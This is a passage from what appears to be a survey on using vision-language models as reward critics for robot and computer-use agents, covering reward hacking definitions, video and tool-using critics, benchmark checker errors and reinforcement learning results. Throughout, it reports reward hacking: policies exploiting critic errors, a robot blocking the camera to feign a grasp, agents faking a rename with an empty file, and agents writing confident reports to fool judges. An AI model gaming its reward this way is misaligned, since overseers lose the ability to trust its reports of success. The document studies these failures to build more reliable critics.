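| Plus keywords about the image | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The columns give the policy's size in billions of parameters. Larger models exploited the reward less, but increasing the size didn't fix the problems caused by a bad reward. With the first reward, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning.

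The third row shows that extra information can make a reward worse. A model can mention objects from the image without using them to answer, and the keyword check rewards this. On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues had a VLM check the evidence instead, and exploitation fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the effect depends on how reliable the check is, but the task changed along with the checker, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

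They also compared three algorithms under an extreme reward function that gave a positive score only to one exact refusal phrase and penalised everything else. GRPO's exploitation rate was between 48% and 53% at every model size tested. RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group, had a rate of 67% to 68%. The rate for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 45.5% at 8 billion parameters. Algorithms that learn efficiently can also be efficient at learning from a bad reward. All the models tested, and the judge, came from one family.

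### What counts as reward hacking?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let C(π) be the return that policy π earns from the critic and T(π) its return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ in the set under consideration such that

C(π) < C(π′) and T(π) > T(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ increases the critic's reward but makes the true result worse. The definition is met if such a switch is possible, even if training would never make it.

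That makes the definition very strict. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. In any other case, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. Uniform errors are safe by this definition, since e₀ + JP ranks policies as P does when J is positive. Almost any other error makes the critic hackable in principle.

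Skalse and colleagues suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training rather than as specifications to optimise, although they add that their strict definition weakens this conclusion. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice, which starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, on which the substitute reward and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the substitute leads to a lower true reward than the base policy gets. If training stops early enough, a critic that is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition can still cause no reward hacking under this one.

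### Right about the sentence, wrong about the intention

So far, the true reward has been whatever the instruction literally asks for, but users usually want more than that. A robot told to put the red book in the grey box might knock over a lamp on the way, and a desktop agent told to free up disk space might delete the user's photos. Both agents did what the instruction literally asked, so a critic that gives them full reward is correct by that standard. A test of precision and recall would also count these rewards as correct, because its labels usually come from the same instruction.

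Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show when a reward can safely leave something out. The robot can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. If its reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, a choice that scores higher is never worse overall. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would rather have the other two clean. Omissions are safe as long as everything left out matters less in total than any single thing the reward includes. An intact lamp may well matter more to the owner than where the book is, so a reward that covers only the book's location may not be safe.

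Gupta and Joshi distinguish errors in judging a criterion from errors in the criterion itself. In one study they review, language models were trained on medical questions, with a judge scoring their answers against written lists of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't really meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, this share didn't grow. Yet when other judges compared the trained model's answers with the original model's without using the list, they preferred the original on 78.4% of the questions. The strong judge had applied the list correctly, but the list didn't capture what makes a good answer.

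Programmed checkers have the same weakness, since they test only what someone thought to include. A VLM, by contrast, may recognise a broken lamp as a bad result without a rule about lamps, provided the prompt allows that judgment and the camera shows the lamp. Demo2Reward can't learn about such damage from its examples, because they all come from successful demonstrations. Adding "and don't damage anything" to every instruction would help with obvious cases, but would cause more false negatives when the critic is unsure what counts as damage.

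### Will stronger models solve the problem?

There is good evidence that stronger VLMs make better critics. Describe and Assess ranked attempts more accurately as its underlying model improved, and the strong medical judge avoided the weak one's growing errors. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy left a policy worse than it started, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. If critics keep getting better, many of the errors in this section should become rare.

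The opposing view is that a stronger policy will find whatever errors remain. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping it. In Gupta and Joshi's review, larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Without reference answers, one judge rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because the strong model's mistakes were more convincing. In another study, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the separate, stronger judge used for evaluation.

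Yet in Yao and colleagues' experiments, larger policies exploited the reward less. A likely reason is that they could get more of it by completing the task. This would fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation occurred only on hard problems. A stronger policy might then be safer on the same tasks, but developers tend to give stronger policies harder tasks, which the policies again rarely complete.

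Better critics will allow training on harder tasks, but the evidence doesn't support relying on a critic just because it scored well before training. Its false positive rate can change as the policy does, and the reward can rise whether the agent is improving or exploiting the critic's errors. The most direct safeguard is to have people or a programmed checker judge a sample of the agent's attempts throughout training, and to stop training if the reward no longer tracks true success. Developers of computer-use agents have also tried having several judges vote and retraining the critic on the agent's own attempts.

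## How can a critic judge work done on a computer screen?

In *General Computer Interaction Agents*, Jacob Valdez proposes the General Computer Interaction Language Alignment Critic, which would cover anything a person can do with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Valdez plans to collect recordings of computer use, train the critic on them to measure how well a series of actions matches an instruction, and later use it to guide an agent's keystrokes and mouse movements. The page is undated and unfinished, and its sections on background, datasets and architecture are empty. It reports no results, so it provides no evidence that the idea works.

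Valdez expects language to be useful because graphical interfaces are already full of it. Tasks on a computer shift and overlap, however, so Valdez lists estimating progress, completion and reward among the difficulties. Checking that actions match an instruction is also different from checking the result. When an agent renames a file, for example, every action up to the last keystroke can match the instruction while the file still has its old name. Most critics that other teams have built for computer use therefore judge whether the agent completed the task.

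### What makes screens hard to judge

When an agent renames a file, the label under one icon changes and almost everything else on the screen stays the same. On a 1280 × 720 screen, that label might cover 900 of the 921,600 pixels, or about 0.1%. If a critic shrinks the screenshot to save computation, the label may become unreadable.

Attempts can also be long. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 attempts to test critics for computer use, and some ran to 100 steps. Failed attempts were markedly longer than successful ones, so a critic has more to review in the cases it most needs to catch.

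The hardest problem is that the screen often doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. In *Interactive Reward Agent*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 321 attempts at desktop tasks by the evidence a judge would need. The visible interface was typically enough for only 40. For another 192, the judge had to inspect a file the agent had produced, and for the remaining 89 it had to look up something like a saved setting.

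Hidden state causes both false positives and false negatives. A document can look finished even though the agent never saved it. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, an agent correctly updated a spreadsheet from the command line, but the open window didn't refresh, and a VLM judged the attempt a failure based on the old numbers.

*Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) describes the problem with information theory. Let Y be 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, let O be the last screenshot, and let S be the state of the visible window. If whatever decides success lies outside that window, then

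I(Y; O | S) = 0

Once S is known, the screenshot adds no information about Y. If the folder looks the same after a proper rename as after the trick with the empty final.txt, a critic that scores only the last screenshot must give both attempts the same score, regardless of its training. It can avoid false positives only by rejecting both, unless it can inspect the result another way, such as by opening the file. The argument doesn't apply if the window shows a clue, such as a file size of 0 bytes.

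A recording of the whole attempt may show the agent deleting draft.txt, but it won't reveal a failed save if no warning appears on screen.

### A critic that watches the recording

In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the Execution Video Reward Model to predict whether an agent completed a task, given the instruction and a video of the attempt. The video consists of one screenshot taken after each step, so a 40-step attempt becomes 40 frames however long it lasted. Because the critic doesn't receive the agent's actions or written reasoning, it can judge agents with very different designs.

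The training set has about 53,000 examples. About 23,000 are recordings of people at work from AgentNet, and 7,000 come from ScaleCUA. Both collections consist mainly of successes. The other 23,000 are attempts by 30 agents at 361 OSWorld tasks. OSWorld's checkers counted 32% of these as successes, so the critic also trained on more than 15,000 failures by actual agents, far more than most robot critics had.

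To get failures from the other two collections, the team wrote false instructions for real recordings, much as *RoboReward* does for robot video. GPT-5.2 looked at part of a successful recording and wrote an instruction that made sense in the same windows but didn't match what the recording showed. For the rename, this could be "make a copy of draft.txt called final.txt". GPT-5.2 also explained the mismatch and identified the step where it first became clear. People then checked the examples and kept only the good ones.

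### Leaving out what doesn't change

A VLM divides each frame into patches, and a long video at full resolution has too many of them to fit in a GPU's memory. Song and colleagues use two rules to reduce the number:

1. Within a frame, join neighbouring patches whose features differ by less than 0.3, and drop any joined region of more than 40 patches.
2. Across frames, compare each patch with the last version kept at the same position. Drop it if their cosine similarity is above 0.9999. Otherwise, keep it and use it for later comparisons.

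The critic receives only the patches that pass both rules. When the agent renames the file, the first rule removes the plain background of the folder window because it is one large region. The toolbar passes the first rule because its icons differ from each other, but the second rule drops it after the first frame. The patches containing the file's name stay because they change as the agent types. Slow changes also pass eventually, because the second rule compares each patch with the last version kept, not with the previous frame.

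In combination, the rules could hide a deletion. When draft.txt disappears, plain background takes its place. The new patches pass the second rule because they have changed, but the first rule may remove them as part of a large uniform region. Song and colleagues suspect that the first rule does sometimes discard decisive details. They compared the rules on the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of the critic:

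| Rules used | Accuracy | Recall | Memory for 50 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform regions only | 77.6% | 72.6% | 56 GiB |
| Unchanged patches only | 80.3% | 79.3% | 68 GiB |
| Both | 80.1% | 82.5% | 49.5 GiB |

Adding the first rule to the second saves a lot of memory with almost no loss of accuracy. The saved memory makes room for higher resolution. For the 8-billion-parameter version, going from 360 to 720 lines per frame raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7% and recall from 80.5% to 87.7%.

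### How well the video critic works

The team tested the critic on 789 examples held out from training, about half of them successes. The 8-billion-parameter version had 84.7% accuracy, 87.7% recall and 82.9% precision. The table shows accuracy for each group of examples.

| Critic | Agents on Ubuntu | People on Ubuntu | macOS and Windows | Android | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution Video Reward Model, 8B | 82.5% | 84.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% | 84.7% |
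| Seed-2.0 Pro | 85.1% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 78.0% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.4% | 71.2% | 75.6% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before this training | 71.4% | 69.0% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro date from late 2025, and ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro from early 2026. The results show that training greatly improved a small model, but they don't show that it would beat current models such as GPT-6 Astra.

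The first column is the most relevant to reinforcement learning because its failures are real agent failures. On these, the trained critic only tied with GPT-5.2 and did slightly worse than Seed-2.0 Pro. Its overall lead comes from the other columns, where most failures are successful recordings paired with false instructions, made the same way as its training data. *RoboReward*'s results showed the same pattern. However, the first column covers only ten tasks, which is too few to be conclusive.

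Song and colleagues also conclude that video works better than a few screenshots. They compared their trained critic with untrained models that received screenshots, so part of the difference must come from the training.

The critic can also locate the first error. To score this, the team divides the overlap between the predicted and true time ranges by the total time the two ranges cover. If the error lasts from second 12 to second 15 and the critic marks seconds 11 to 15, the score is 3/4. On 200 examples in which people had marked the true ranges, the critic scored higher than all the models it was compared with. A developer can use the location to find the wrong click without watching the whole recording.

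A critic that sees only one frame per step can miss a message that appears and disappears between two actions. *CUA-Suite* (2026) contains continuous video, at 30 frames per second, of about 10,000 expert demonstrations in 87 professional applications. It is meant partly for training critics. The demonstrations are all successes, so a developer would still need to find failures elsewhere.

### Testing critics on agents' attempts

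*CUARewardBench* (2025) tests critics on 272 attempts at OSWorld tasks by seven agents, 139 of them successful. It also tests them on 346 individual actions, of which 182 helped the agent and 164 set it back. People labelled the attempts, counting one as a failure if the agent did harm that someone would have to undo. The team left out attempts of 25 steps or more and tasks that no agent or nearly every agent had solved.

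The best single model was GLM-4.5V, an open-weight VLM with 106 billion parameters. Its results depended on how strict the prompt was:

| Critic | Precision, attempts | Recall, attempts | Precision, actions | Recall, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V, strict prompt | 82.9% | 77.0% | 69.5% | 66.1% |
| GLM-4.5V, lenient prompts | 76.8% | 92.8% | 64.0% | 89.0% |
| Three judgments, unanimous | 89.8% | 56.8% | 81.7% | 48.9% |

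A critic that approved every action would have a precision of 53%, so these models were not very good at judging single steps. The method in the last row combines two models and different prompts, and gives a verdict only if all three judgments agree. Its verdicts are more reliable, but on these figures it gives none for about a third of attempts and more than half of actions. The team didn't test it in reinforcement learning.

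Training for computer use didn't reliably make models better critics. GUI-Owl-32B, a computer-use agent built on a Qwen model, was a worse critic than the original model and wrote much shorter reasoning. A critic trained on 860 attempts at 43 tasks in the Chrome browser recognised only 20.1% of successes.

The team then examined 53 of GLM-4.5V's mistakes:

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
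| Reasoning | 35.8% | It saw that the agent had set the decimal separator correctly, then talked itself out of the right answer |
| Reading the image | 30.2% | It missed that the last few characters of a line had no strike-through |
| Recognising actions | 17.0% | It thought the agent hadn't clicked "OK" |
| Knowledge of the software | 15.1% | It accepted a magnified screen when the user wanted larger text |
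| No evidence on screen | 1.9% | It couldn't see whether an image file was under 600 KB |

Only one error came from hidden state, although Shi and colleagues found that most of their tasks needed evidence from outside the visible interface. Both findings can be true because a critic can often infer the correct result from the screen. If the agent chose the right menu items and no error message appeared, the file probably exists.

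Newer models do better but have a consistent bias. Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested 27 models on the OSReward attempts, which come from the web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Each model received the last five screenshots and the agent's written reasoning and actions. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%. On the 284 hardest attempts, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, which is no better than calling every attempt a failure, since about 70% of them failed.

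In about two-thirds of their errors, the models accepted an incomplete task, and this seems to be largely because they rely on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of the verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average. Changing the selection of screenshots altered only 5% to 7% of verdicts. An agent trained with these judges might therefore learn to raise its reward by writing more confident reports. A critic that receives only video, like Song and colleagues', can't be misled by such reports, but it loses useful information, such as text the agent typed earlier.

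### Letting the critic open the file

A critic with access to the computer can look for the missing evidence itself. The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) starts with the last screenshot, looks at earlier ones if that isn't enough, and finally queries the system for things like file attributes and settings.

Shi and colleagues first have a VLM write a list of conditions. For the rename, it might write that final.txt exists, that draft.txt doesn't, and that the contents are unchanged. The VLM then chooses a tool to check each condition, such as a command that reads a file, and the reward is the share of conditions that hold. With GPT-5.5 as the model, accuracy rose from 78.5% with only the first and last screenshots to 86.9% with the full method. The median check used 14,900 tokens, about five times as many as a judgment from screenshots.

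Access to the computer helps only if the model uses it well. When a smaller Qwen model could look for evidence only by clicking through the interface, its precision improved but its recall fell sharply. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model took its failure to find evidence as a sign that the agent had failed. With file and system tools and the list of conditions, the same model reached 85.0% accuracy.

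*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter rules of evidence. The agent's statement that it has finished never counts as proof. When the computer is available, the critic counts a condition as met only if stored data, such as a file or database, supports it, and as unmet only if two separate checks contradict it. Otherwise, the critic can abstain. The method can also use a record of the computer's state before the attempt, which a critic would need to confirm that final.txt has the same contents as the old draft.txt.

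The table shows results on OSWorld, using the benchmark's own checkers as the standard and Gemini 3 Flash as the model throughout. Abstentions count as failures.

| Method | Accuracy | Recall | Failures wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM with the recorded attempt | 73.4% | 75.0% | 27.9% |
| Checker written by a model | 75.9% | 78.1% | 25.9% |
| VeriCUA | 79.5% | 71.3% | 13.9% |

VeriCUA halved the false positive rate but lowered recall somewhat, which is usually worthwhile when successes are rare. It gave a verdict on 78% of attempts, and 88.7% of those verdicts were correct. Its main limitation is that it needs the computer in the state the agent left it. For an old recording, it can only check the saved frames and logs, and it falls back on an ordinary VLM judgment when those are inconclusive.

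### Programmed checkers make mistakes too

All the OSWorld figures in that table measure agreement with checkers that are sometimes wrong. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two VLMs reviewed every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104, including all on which the VLMs disagreed.

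They concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had succeeded and the checker had rejected its solution. In another seven (4.7%), the task was broken; one asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine without a battery. The share of wrong verdicts was 17.5% (10 of 57) for OSWorld and zero (0 of 24) for WorkArena, whose checkers inspect records in a business application. These are rough estimates, because the samples are small and the two groups of people agreed only moderately well with each other.

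About 13% of the Execution Video Reward Model's failure verdicts were wrong on its own benchmark, from which Song and colleagues had removed unsolvable tasks. This is close to the checkers' 10.7%, but it doesn't make the critic as good as a checker, because the share of wrong failure verdicts depends on how many attempts succeed, and the critic also accepted about 18% of failures. Dong and colleagues' audit gives no matching figure for checkers because it covers only failure verdicts.

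Zhang and colleagues, who developed Veritas, did look for checkers that accept wrong solutions, and found that this was the more common fault in the benchmarks they audited. On 36 of 106 programming tasks, the checker gave full marks to a correct solution with one piece missing. On 33 of 146 customer-service tasks, the checker rejected an agent that did nothing, but accepted a near miss. These aren't desktop tasks, but a desktop checker that tests only whether final.txt exists would make the same kind of mistake. They also audited a benchmark that uses a model as the judge. On 72 of its 500 tasks, the judge changed its verdict when given the same input twice, which a simple file check wouldn't do.

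Checker errors can make a critic look worse than it is. In a pilot study for OSReward, even the best VLM judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' checkers on about a quarter of desktop verdicts. The VeriCUA team had another model review suspected labelling errors without knowing which side had given which verdict, and it agreed with VeriCUA in 63% of cases. A model's review is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of these disagreements come from checker errors. Such errors can also enter a critic's training data. Song and colleagues, for example, took their OSWorld labels from the benchmark's checkers.

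### Judging the steps along the way

Even a perfect check of the final state gives the same zero to an agent that fails immediately and to one that fails just before the end. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent must complete in order. People spent more than 5,000 hours labelling individual steps of recorded attempts. For each step, they noted which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal.

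The team then tested whether a VLM could do the same job when given a whole attempt in one query. The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a second person who labelled the steps independently. Scores are F1 out of 100, averaged over the possible answers.

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
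| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at recognising a completed subgoal, but much worse at deciding whether a single step helped. A developer who wants denser rewards would therefore do better to reward completed subgoals than individual steps. Judging all 305 tasks cost about $250, or 82 cents per attempt.

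Subgoals show partial progress that a check of the final state would miss. Qwen 3.6 27B completed every feasible subgoal in only 10.2% of tasks, but completed 29.0% of feasible subgoals overall. Subgoals also help identify what went wrong. Only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 78.2% of its keyboard actions, and it often missed the button it was aiming for. For Claude Opus 5, 89.0% of clicks made progress. Yet in one attempt where it completed every subgoal, Opus 5 spent 59 steps in a row on irrelevant actions, which a check of the result alone would not reveal.

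The choice of judge may affect some of these comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores as judge placed it below four other models on completed tasks, which made Wang and colleagues less concerned that it would favour itself. But the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places on completed subgoals.

A fixed list of subgoals can also penalise a good solution. OSWorld-Pro lists each subgoal with the application it requires, so if a rename task had "select draft.txt in the file manager" as a subgoal, an agent that renamed the file with one terminal command would fail that subgoal. The judge also works from screenshots, so it could approve every step even if final.txt is empty.

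## Can a critic's score train an agent that uses a keyboard and mouse?

Valdez's plan ends with a critic that guides an agent's keystrokes and mouse movements. Critics have already trained agents that click buttons and fill in text boxes, and some of these agents then did much better on tests that the critic did not score. There is far less evidence that this works for agents that control individual keys and pointer movements. Training them is difficult partly because they almost never succeed by chance.

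### What the agent can do at each step

An agent with raw input uses a computer roughly as a person does, pressing and releasing single keys and sliding the pointer across the screen. The agent in *SIMA 2* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, plays video games with 96 keys, mouse clicks and small mouse movements relative to the current position, so it has to steer the pointer to a distant menu item before clicking on it.

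Most computer-use agents issue commands instead of controlling the keyboard and mouse directly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives click(x,y) and type("query") as examples. Software converts each command into pointer movements and key presses, so typing a whole file name takes one decision. Many web agents don't need coordinates, because a program numbers the links, buttons and text boxes on the page and the agent picks a number.

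The interface matters a great deal for an agent that acts at random. A button of 40 × 20 pixels covers 800 of the 2,073,600 pixels on a 1920 × 1080 screen, so a random click hits it about 0.04% of the time.

| Random behaviour | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Clicking four such buttons in a row | 2 in 10¹⁴ |
| Picking the right element four times in a row from 25 numbered ones | 1 in 390,625 |
| Typing "final.txt" with nine presses on a 96-key keyboard | 1 in 7 × 10¹⁷ |

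At a million attempts a day, an agent would need about 120,000 years to click the four buttons once. Until then, every attempt would get a success score of 0.

A perfect progress score would help, because the agent could learn the first click before it had made the other three. The agent would still need about 2,600 random clicks, on average, to hit the first button once. Real critics also misjudge single steps. If a critic approves 90% of right clicks and 10% of wrong ones, only about 0.3% of the random clicks it rewards will be right. A critic's score can therefore train only a policy that is already fairly competent.

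### Where the first successes come from

Agents usually get their first successes from imitation. In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to use five websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. The model completed 4.8% of the test tasks before training and 20.6% after imitating human demonstrations. If every task were equally hard and the agent then learned by comparing groups of eight attempts, this improvement would reduce the share of groups with no successes from 67% to 16%.

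A stronger model can replace the human demonstrators. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, an 8-billion-parameter student first imitates a 70-billion-parameter teacher and then trains with reinforcement learning.

Large pretrained VLMs can often skip this stage when the actions are commands, because they can read labels and know what a "Rename" button is for. In the OSWorld-Pro tests, 89% of Claude Opus 5's clicks made progress. Raw input was much harder for the models of 2025. When the SIMA Team gave ordinary Gemini models a keyboard and mouse in ten game worlds, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks and Gemini Pro 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts.

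One reason to add reinforcement learning to imitation is that a single mistake can take an imitating agent to a screen that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make more. Hu and colleagues cite a result that doubling the length of a task doubles the expected number of mistakes but can, in the worst case, quadruple the loss they cause. Software updates also change the screens after people have recorded the demonstrations.

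### Critics in video games

Critics have been combined with something close to raw input for longest in games. *MineDojo* (2022) introduced MineCLIP, a critic for Minecraft that learned from YouTube videos to score how well a video matches a text. Its scores agreed well with human evaluations, so the team recommended it for judging open-ended "creative" tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) trained a similar critic on a cleaner selection of those videos to make it a better reward.

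*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) turns MineCLIP's score into a reward. The method subtracts 21 from the score, multiplies the result by 0.005 and smooths it over 50 steps. A steady score of 31 would give a bonus of 0.05. The agent receives this bonus only when the score reaches a new maximum for the attempt, so it can't collect more by holding the same score. The bonus guides the agent towards the target item, but success is determined by a programmed check, which gives the agent a reward of 1 when the item appears in its inventory.

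At each step, the agent could choose from about a million combinations of mouse movements, keys and buttons. But the designers replaced the action that opens the inventory with 254 direct crafting commands, so the agent didn't have to navigate the crafting menu, which is the part of Minecraft most like ordinary software.

SIMA 2 sees the same picture as a human player and has to use menus with the mouse. Its core is a Gemini Flash-Lite model that was first trained on recordings of people playing. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a starting point, an instruction and a programmed check. Many of the checks for commercial games read on-screen text, such as a message that the player has collected wood. For some test tasks, the text has to stay visible for several seconds, or the agent has to stop acting soon after it succeeds, which makes an accidental success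 less likely.

The resulting agent completed about twice as many tasks as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players. It also had some success in two games it hadn't trained on. In Minecraft, it completed at least one task in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in only two. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve an agent with raw input, but the reward in this stage came from programmed checks.

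A critic supplied the reward only in a later experiment. The researchers put SIMA 2 into ASKA, a Viking survival game it had never practised, and gave it a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and opening a workshop menu. A separate Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The score also took into account whether the agent avoided unnecessary actions. The researchers had adjusted the Gemini model's prompt until the scores matched people's preferences on a small set of attempts.

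At first, the agent scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people with several hours of experience. However, the same Gemini critic supplied both the reward and these scores, so the scores would also have risen if the agent had learned to exploit the critic.

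A second experiment in ASKA gives better evidence because its result can be judged without the critic. Another Gemini model invented the practice tasks, and researchers then instructed the trained agent by hand to see how far it could get in the game. Within an hour it built a shelter, getting much further than the original SIMA 2 had. But this is one demonstration in one game, and the agent had learned keyboard and mouse control from people and programmed checks before the critic took over.

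### Training web agents on a critic's verdict

Qi and colleagues needed a critic because they wanted their agent to practise on new tasks that had no programmed checker. Their benchmark came with about 1,200 training tasks, each with a checker, but this was too few. In each of eight phases, GPT-4o wrote variations on tasks the agent had failed. The value function estimated the agent's chance of success at each variation, and the method kept 500 with an estimate between 0.05 and 0.75.

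Their critic reads the instruction, the list of past actions and the code of the final web page. It gives a reward of 1 if it assigns a higher probability to "YES" than to "NO". The team trained it on 12,200 examples, mostly attempts by various agents, and used the programmed checkers to label them. They left the critic unchanged while the agent practised. (The paper uses "critic" to mean its value function, which the team did retrain in every phase.) On 100 attempts labelled by hand, the critic was right 79.4% of the time, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4.

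The table shows success rates on 165 test tasks, which the benchmark's own checkers marked.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4.8% | 20.6% | 42.4% |
| GLM-4, 9B | 6.1% | 22.4% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 12.7% | 23.0% | 49.1% |

A critic that was wrong about one time in five helped double the success rate after imitation. Mixing old successes into the training data also mattered. When the team stopped doing this, performance got worse over time. The agent chose from numbered elements, so it never had to aim a pointer.

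*OpenWebRL* (2026) reduces the cost of a large critic by training a model with 8 billion parameters to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts on 12,500 attempts by web agents. The judge's input includes the agent's final answer and action history. These can be useful evidence, but in the OSReward tests an agent's own account strongly influenced the verdict, so the agent might learn to write more persuasive answers.

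### Training desktop agents

In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) use a VLM as the critic. They give it every screenshot from an attempt but none of the agent's text, which might falsely report success. They query the VLM several times and use either a majority or a unanimous vote. In their experiments, false positives did more damage than false negatives.

The earlier example shows how much a unanimous vote could help. In that example, the critic accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and the agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts.

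| Rule for the reward | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| Two of three agree | 97% | 2.8% | 41% |
| All three agree | 73% | 0.1% | 94% |

These numbers assume the three answers are independent, which is far too optimistic. If final.txt looks correct on the screen but is empty, the same model will probably accept it all three times. Voting reduces a critic's random errors but not its consistent ones, which an agent can learn to exploit.

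In ZeroGUI, a VLM also generates the practice tasks, including some impossible ones for which the right answer is to report failure. On OSWorld, the method raised one 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate by 14% and another's by 63%. These are relative increases, so the gains in percentage points may be small. In a second stage, the agent also practises on the test tasks, with the critic's verdict as its only reward, so any gain from that stage is weaker evidence of how the agent would do on new tasks.

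In the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the agent's own model can act as the critic. It reached an F1 score of 83.8 out of 100 at judging whether attempts had succeeded. Rewards rose steadily during training, results on separate benchmarks improved with them, and the team found no substantial reward hacking when they checked the rewards by hand. These results are encouraging, but a model that judges its own work can miss its own errors. If it hasn't learned that a program requires a separate save, it will leave the work unsaved and then approve the result.

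The report also notes that a failed attempt can still contain many correct steps. This may explain why some false positives do little harm. If an agent opens the right folder, selects the right file and then makes a typing error, a mistaken reward mostly reinforces good actions. Rewarding a shortcut, such as creating an empty file, would do more harm.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, use a much simpler critic. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, used without further training, receives only the instruction and the final screenshot, and outputs whether the task is complete. The agent can click, type, scroll and drag. The team wrote 7,560 tasks for 42 applications on each of three operating systems, and set aside a third of the tasks to measure the critic's errors. They used the method described earlier to correct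 each reward for the average effect of those errors.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw reward | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected reward | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One agent per system, raw reward | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One agent per system, corrected reward | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

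Even the raw reward improved every result. This is more important than the gain from the correction, because it means a small critic can train a desktop agent that uses screen coordinates. The correction added another 5.1 percentage points on average with separate agents, but only 1.6 with a shared one.

It isn't clear why the correction helped. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that, in expectation, this kind of rescaling does not affect policy-gradient methods. The benefit may come from the different scale of the rewards, or partly from chance, since they report only one result for each set-up. They also warn that the critic's error rates may change as the agent learns.

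### Yes-or-no questions tied to web pages

All these critics give one verdict on the whole attempt. In *CLIFT*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) wanted a reward for each step and a critic that would still be available after training, when a large judge may be too expensive. They built a list of yes-or-no questions about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it took its answer from the page that holds the information. Each question applies to certain page addresses and has a polarity, which indicates whether "yes" is a good or bad sign.

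During training, the agent attempts a task eight times. Claude Opus 4.6, the judge, compares the attempts and scores every attempt and every step. The agent's underlying model, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, answers the questions about each attempt with the newly trained weights switched off, so that the training doesn't change how it answers.

Many questions turn out to be useless, so each one has to earn its influence. The method tracks two quantities:

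- The lift is the judge's average score for attempts where the answer was "yes", minus its average for attempts where the answer was "no".
- The error level α reflects how often the answer disagrees with the judge about whether an attempt was good.

A question is certified after at least 50 observations if its lift is above 0.02 in size and α is below 0.10. Its weight is then

w = polarity × |lift| × (1 − α/0.10)

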